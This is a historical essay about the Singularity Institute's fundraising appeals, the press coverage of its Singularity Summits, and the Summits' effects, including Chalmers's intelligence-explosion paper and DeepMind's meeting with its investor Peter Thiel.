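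In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI threatened human survival and that Friendly AI would be enormously valuable if it came first, but his intuition was that SIAI's particular work wouldn't help. He admitted that he knew little about AI, but said that the people who should know more mostly ignored SIAI's arguments or shared his doubts. He noted that many impressive people had spoken at the Summit, "but few explicitly endorse your mission". Kurzweil's or Randi's name on the programme could sell tickets without giving donors any evidence about whether SIAI could make AI safe.

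SIAI answered that Thiel and Tallinn did endorse it. Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal to SIAI's ideas, had found nobody, and was now a donor. Karnofsky hadn't known about Tallinn and said that talking to him might help change his own mind. Tallinn's search is some evidence for the ideas, but Karnofsky already accepted many of them. His doubts were about the team and its approach, and Thiel and Tallinn were both technology entrepreneurs with no record in AI research.

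Karnofsky asked for achievements that an outsider could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products. SIAI said it was working on publications, but that sharing general insights into AI could help somebody build an unfriendly AI first. He suggested working on something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation. SIAI disagreed, though it said it might change its mind. SIAI's caution was consistent with its fears, but donors had little evidence of progress that they could check.

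The two sides did agree that a minute chance of a vast benefit was not a good enough reason to donate. This concession mattered because it meant SIAI had to show a reasonable chance of success, which Anissimov had not tried to do in the December appeal.

### The other drives and the donor list

SIAI ran similar drives before and after. MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009) promised "unusually good philanthropic returns" and $100,000 in matching funds. SIAI's blog lists the post under McCabe. The money would have helped the institute, which had reported a theft of $118,803 that year, according to Reinhart. Donors could choose a research proposal to support, but most gave to the general fund, which received about $78,000 of the $100,000.

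Anissimov signed a reminder in the last days of that drive, when it was $11,840 short. By one running count, 45 people gave $4,500, or about $100 each, after the reminder appeared on LessWrong. No other figure comes as close to measuring what one of his appeals raised, although the deadline would have brought in some of those gifts anyway. In MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010), SIAI announced that it had reached its goal.

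MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) is unsigned, so there is no basis for crediting it to Anissimov. About twenty backers put up the matching money, which was to fund research and help stage that year's Summit. Yudkowsky described the drive as a way to tide SIAI over until the conference in October. When the drive had raised only $39,000, he promised to publish chapters of his Harry Potter fan fiction faster as the total rose. According to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011), the drive met its goal two days early.

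In 2011 Anissimov went through thousands of PayPal records to list the people who had given SIAI $1,000 or more over the previous few years. He had to pick out payments for Summit tickets by eye, because they were mixed in with the gifts. Two tickets at $585 come to $1,170, so a single mistake could put someone who had only bought tickets on the list. He called the list his best effort and asked people to tell him about omissions. Reinhart took his 2010 figures for large gifts from SIAI's donor page, probably this same list.

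The list mattered because SIAI depended heavily on large donors. Reinhart found that Thiel and two others had given a total of $323,000 in 2007. SIAI told Karnofsky that Thiel alone had given $250,000 over the past year, as much as the Tallinn–Evans drive had raised.

### Five per cent of income

Anissimov asked his own readers for a much larger commitment. The New Atlantis quoted a post in which he urged them to support the Existential Risk Reduction Career Network. Lifeboat Foundation's *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network* (2010) describes it as a network for people who want fairly well-paid jobs so that they can donate a substantial part of their income to nonprofits working on existential risks. Anissimov invited readers to join "an elite group of far-sighted individuals" by giving at least 5% of their income. Those who wanted "to make their lives actually mean something" could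 find a job through the network. The post probably dates from 2011, because a commenter joked about Harold Camping, a preacher who had predicted that the world would end in May of that year.

Someone earning $60,000 who gave 5% would donate $3,000 a year, and about 170 such donors would have covered SIAI's estimated budget. In the December appeal Anissimov had at least sketched an argument, but here he offered membership of an elite and a meaningful life. That might move people who already agreed with him, but it was a poor way to win over anyone who suspected a cult.

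The New Atlantis's writer didn't mind the request for money, and thought people might as well pay for the causes they believed in. The writer did object to Anissimov's post the next day, which replied to Charles Stross. Stross, a science fiction author, doubted the Singularity and saw possible reasons to regulate AI research heavily. "Governments are not going to stop us," Anissimov wrote, adding that if one country shut them down, they would go to another. The writer called this "the logic of crusading totalitarianism".

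That is too strong, since Anissimov had written "within reason" and was proposing to move abroad, not to force anybody. But his reply to Stross fits badly with his appeal. Somebody who gives 5% of their income to make extinction less likely may well want governments to be able to stop a dangerous project, and Anissimov was promising to get around those governments. One reader of The New Atlantis agreed with him that existential risk was a worthy cause, but planned to donate instead to two groups that might oppose transhumanism.

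## Did the Summits make more people aware of AI risk?

The Summits brought the Singularity coverage in national magazines, but most of the articles included little of SIAI's warning about AI risk. The Summits had a clearer effect on a few individuals, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind, who seem to have met their first big investor through the conference, and a philosopher who wrote a much-cited paper on the intelligence explosion. There is no known survey of how many people first heard of AI risk through the Summits, so nobody can quantify their effect on the wider public.

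Few people in the hall were probably new to the subject. A writer for The New Atlantis (2009) found the first day of the 2009 Summit "rather dry and technical" and wondered whether the speakers thought they were "preaching to an audience already well acquainted with the basics". Recordings reached many more people. Reinhart put the number in the hundreds of thousands in *SIAI*, but he did not say which talks they watched, and at least one talk, on regenerating mice, was not about AI.

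### What reporters passed on

The fullest account of the danger was Bailey's 2007 article in Reason, published before Anissimov became media director. Bailey opened by asking whether a super-smart AI would keep humans as pets or turn the whole Earth, people included, into "computronium", matter rearranged to do computing. He explained SIAI's aim in the second paragraph and devoted about half the article to how such a machine might go wrong and what might prevent it.

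Bailey covered Omohundro's argument that AIs would grab resources, as well as the speakers' disagreements about remedies. J. Storrs Hall, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, wanted to give AIs something like a conscience, because fixed moral rules go out of date. Yudkowsky made a similar point, saying that if the ancient Greeks had built AIs, those AIs would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. James Hughes, a transhumanist, suggested letting only governments own dangerous AIs, as they do nuclear weapons. Bailey distrusted governments, and concluded that if such AIs were dangerous, everyone should support SIAI's attempt to build a friendly one first.

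Two years later, Myers led her Forbes article with the believers and their gadgets. The crowd's favourite talk was about robotic cars, and a linked picture gallery was titled "The Transhumanists Arrive". Myers gave two sentences to Vassar's comparison of future humans to jellyfish, without explaining why people would become powerless or what SIAI hoped to do about it. She did quote a sceptic who had not attended, a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley who said that nobody there ever mentioned the Singularity. She ended by saying the futurists' vision "seems to have our best interests at heart", although SIAI's main argument was that good intentions would not be enough.

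The New Atlantis also concentrated on the believers, with much less sympathy. The master of ceremonies introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there, and The New Atlantis granted that there was "certainly some truth to that". On the second day, a moderator asked whether scientists should give up their other work and concentrate on AI. The New Atlantis sarcastically supplied the presumed reason, that "Our Very Existence Depends Upon It". A reader of the first day's post compared the Singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven, and the writer largely agreed. This coverage mentioned the stakes, but as a sign of the audience's fervour.

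Immortality became the press's favourite angle on the later Summits. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, on the 2010 conference, described its subjects as building robots and "making us immortal", then asked whether they were leading everyone to a "nerdocalypse". Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*, which quotes the opening of that article, led with Vassar's prediction that either robots would kill you and everyone you love "or you are going to live forever". That line mentions the danger but doesn't explain why a robot would want to kill anybody. In 2012 Mic's *Human Immortality* put living forever in the headline. Its opening quotations include one about friendly AI being "the key to saving the world", after others about death, genes and exponential functions.

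The most prominent report was Lev Grossman's cover story in TIME, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". SIAI's page on the Summits dates it to 2010, but Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* (2011) gives the issue date as 21 February 2011. The mistake probably arose because the Summit Grossman described took place in August 2010. He began with Kurzweil's appearance on a television game show in 1965. He introduced Singularity University first, then SIAI, which he described as an organization that Thiel advised and that held an annual conference. TIME's one-line summary described a moment "when humans and machines merge", which is Kurzweil's idea of the Singularity rather than SIAI's.

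People interpreted the story very differently. Foresight called the coverage "generally favorable". Fight Aging!'s *In 2045, the End of Aging?* (2011) presented it as a timetable for defeating old age. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* found it ominous and warned that AI might make the human species obsolete by 2045. So some readers did come away worried, but about a date rather than a machine's goals, which were the subject of SIAI's argument.

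SIAI shared the blame for this with reporters, because its press releases featured Kurzweil, brain implants and regenerating mice and hardly mentioned the danger of AI.

### Anissimov's list of outlets

A biography of Anissimov at World Transformed says that nine outlets, including TIME, Forbes, NPR, The New York Times and Playboy, covered SIAI "under" his tenure as media director. It does not say that he pitched any of these stories, and no reporter at these outlets is known to have credited him with one.

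There are other good explanations for the coverage. Kurzweil was a bestselling author whom reporters would have followed anyway, and TIME built its cover story largely around him. SIAI had also received a long, sympathetic report in Reason before Anissimov took the job. He talked to journalists and may well have helped some of them find speakers or get their facts right, but the list would look much the same if he had only taken calls from reporters. The biography's last item is better evidence of his own reach, because it says John Rennie, a former editor-in-chief of Scientific American, featured Anissimov's writing in an article for IEEE Spectrum.

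### Would exposure make the subject respectable?

Reinhart thought the Summit was valuable even if the coverage was shallow. Yudkowsky had said of "future shock" that people become enthusiastic when they meet an idea slightly stranger than those they are used to, become frightened if it is much stranger, and might burn you at the stake if it is stranger still. Reinhart built on this, arguing that favourable press coverage reduces the shock by making strange ideas familiar. Experts who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule would then feel free to work on the problem, a few curious people would move from vague speculation to practical solutions, and visitors who met at the conference would go on to fund or organise the work. Because the Summit paid for itself, SIAI would get these benefits for free.

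Anissimov admitted that a conference's success is hard to judge because most of the benefits come later. He cited attendance and press coverage as evidence of success, but named no expert who had taken up the subject because of either. Coverage can also make an idea less respectable. Myers mentioned the "cargo-cult enthusiasm" around the Singularity, and Scientific American introduced one of the 2009 speakers by assuring readers that he "was not, in fact, insane".

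Zack Davis, a writer who has followed Yudkowsky's work since the 2000s, told New York Times reporter Cade Metz in 2025 that Kurzweil's sort of futurism, with its immortality and superintelligence, is easy to mistake for a religion. Davis thought Yudkowsky had more influence on Silicon Valley because he first wrote a long series of essays on how to reason, which made sense to people who already thought in scientific terms. If Davis is right, the Summits were headlined by the less persuasive of the two men. They did bring people together, though. Davis first met Vassar at a meetup after the 2008 Summit, though he hadn't attended the Summit itself, and described that period as the founding of the community around Yudkowsky.

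Tallinn gave a more measured assessment in a call with Karnofsky in May 2011. According to *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he thought SIAI's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI at all. SIAI was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and the AI developers he talked to did not always know about it. He valued the Summit as a place for "discussing and disseminating these ideas".

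But when Karnofsky asked whether SIAI should raise awareness or develop tools, Tallinn answered that "clearly tools are more valuable than awareness". His example was "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved abnormally. Karnofsky replied that this depended on whether SIAI's team could build such tools. If it could not, publicity might still be the most useful thing it did.

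Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared the situation to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought nobody understood the situation that well, and that the steps people took to defuse the bomb might be the most likely to set it off.

### What Chalmers did with his invitation

David Chalmers is the best example of Reinhart's theory. He had been interested in these ideas since he was a student, and the invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit prompted him to think about them further. The New Atlantis, which disliked much of the programme, called his talk "far and away the best" of the first day. In 2010 he published a written version, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", in the Journal of Consciousness Studies.

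Chalmers asked whether there is good reason to expect an intelligence explosion and how people could improve the chances of a good outcome. SIAI was asking the same questions. Academics had mostly left them to internet forums and popular books, but the journal later commissioned more than twenty commentaries on the paper and a reply from Chalmers. The Australian National University lists 427 citations and says the paper encouraged philosophers of mind to take the Singularity more seriously.

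He might eventually have written something similar anyway, given his long interest. But he said the invitation had renewed his attention, and the paper that followed was about the risk as well as the promise. None of the magazine stories is as clearly connected to serious work on the problem.

### How DeepMind found its investor

Demis Hassabis came to the 2010 Summit with another purpose, which was to raise money for a company he was founding with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build artificial general intelligence. *Singularity Summit 2010* (2010), a blog post from that June, lists him last in a sample of thirteen speakers, as a research fellow at a neuroscience unit in London. His talk, which DeepMind (2019) later included in its podcast notes, was about using neuroscience to build artificial general intelligence.

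In 2018 Hassabis, in *Far from being just a game*, recalled trying for a long time to meet a well-known venture capitalist. He finally got an invitation to speak at an AI conference where he could meet the investor briefly, but hundreds of other people with business ideas would be there too. Hassabis had read that the investor was a strong chess player, so he talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of pitching his company. The investor was intrigued, listened to the full pitch the next day and invested.

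Hassabis named neither the investor nor the conference, but later accounts name both. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, his biographer Sebastian Mallaby said Hassabis met Thiel at the "Singularity Conference" in San Francisco and told the same chess story. *Book Review*, a summary of Mallaby's biography, adds that Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Thiel. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times profile, also says Yudkowsky made the introduction and dates it to 2010.

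Accounts disagree about where Hassabis and Thiel had their conversation about chess. Business Insider, citing The New York Times, placed it at a party in Thiel's home. The simplest explanation is that Thiel gave a party around the time of the Summit. Either way, the invitation to speak gave Hassabis his chance to meet Thiel, so the Summit almost certainly helped DeepMind find its first major investor.

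Thiel invested about $2.25 million, nine times what he had given SIAI over the year before February 2011. Mallaby thought that nobody else would have been "crazy enough" to back an AI start-up whose first product was more than a decade away. That may be an exaggeration, but Hassabis had already failed to raise money for an earlier company in London. Tallinn invested in DeepMind's later rounds and ended up with about 1%. Google bought the company in 2014 for £400 million.

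So the conference that SIAI founded partly to warn people about advanced AI also helped to build it. Warning people about AI sometimes led them to build it too. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis met Elon Musk because Thiel had backed both. Musk said that people could escape to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis answered that his AI could build a rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. He tried and failed to buy DeepMind, then helped found OpenAI as a rival in 2015.

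Whether this was a good outcome depends partly on who would have built advanced AI otherwise. DeepMind's founders took the risk seriously, and when they sold to Google they negotiated for a committee to oversee the safe use of their work. *Book Review* calls that plan "a complete failure". SIAI reasoned that what mattered most was working out how to make AI friendly before anybody built a powerful one. The Summit helped a company start building powerful AI when SIAI had made so little progress on making it friendly, which was a drawback even if nobody there intended it.

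### The sale and the change of plan

SIAI sold the conference to Singularity University in late 2012 and agreed to change its own name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. It told supporters in its December newsletter that it had spent twelve years largely on building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". SIAI expected to co-produce the conference in some later years, but the event soon lost public attention. Davis told Metz in 2025 that "you haven't heard of the Singularity Summit since".

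The institute judged its success by whether the community had grown large enough to supply researchers it could hire, if it could afford them. It did not claim to have informed the public. The newsletter contains a little evidence of what was to come. It describes a week-long workshop on the mathematics of Friendly AI, whose four participants thought they had produced the equivalent of one to three papers.

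It's also unclear how much of that community came from the Summits. Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer thanked in the newsletter for transcribing videos of the 2012 conference, had first become interested through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The reporter whose profile DT Next reprinted wrote that employees of leading AI companies routinely told him the same book had also inspired their choice of career.

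MIRI returned to public communication in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Vassar pointed to a copy during a conversation with Metz and Davis that October and said that communicating this sort of argument had been "everybody's goal all the time". If so, the Summits' publicity served that goal poorly, since most readers of the coverage read far more about living forever than about the danger of AI.
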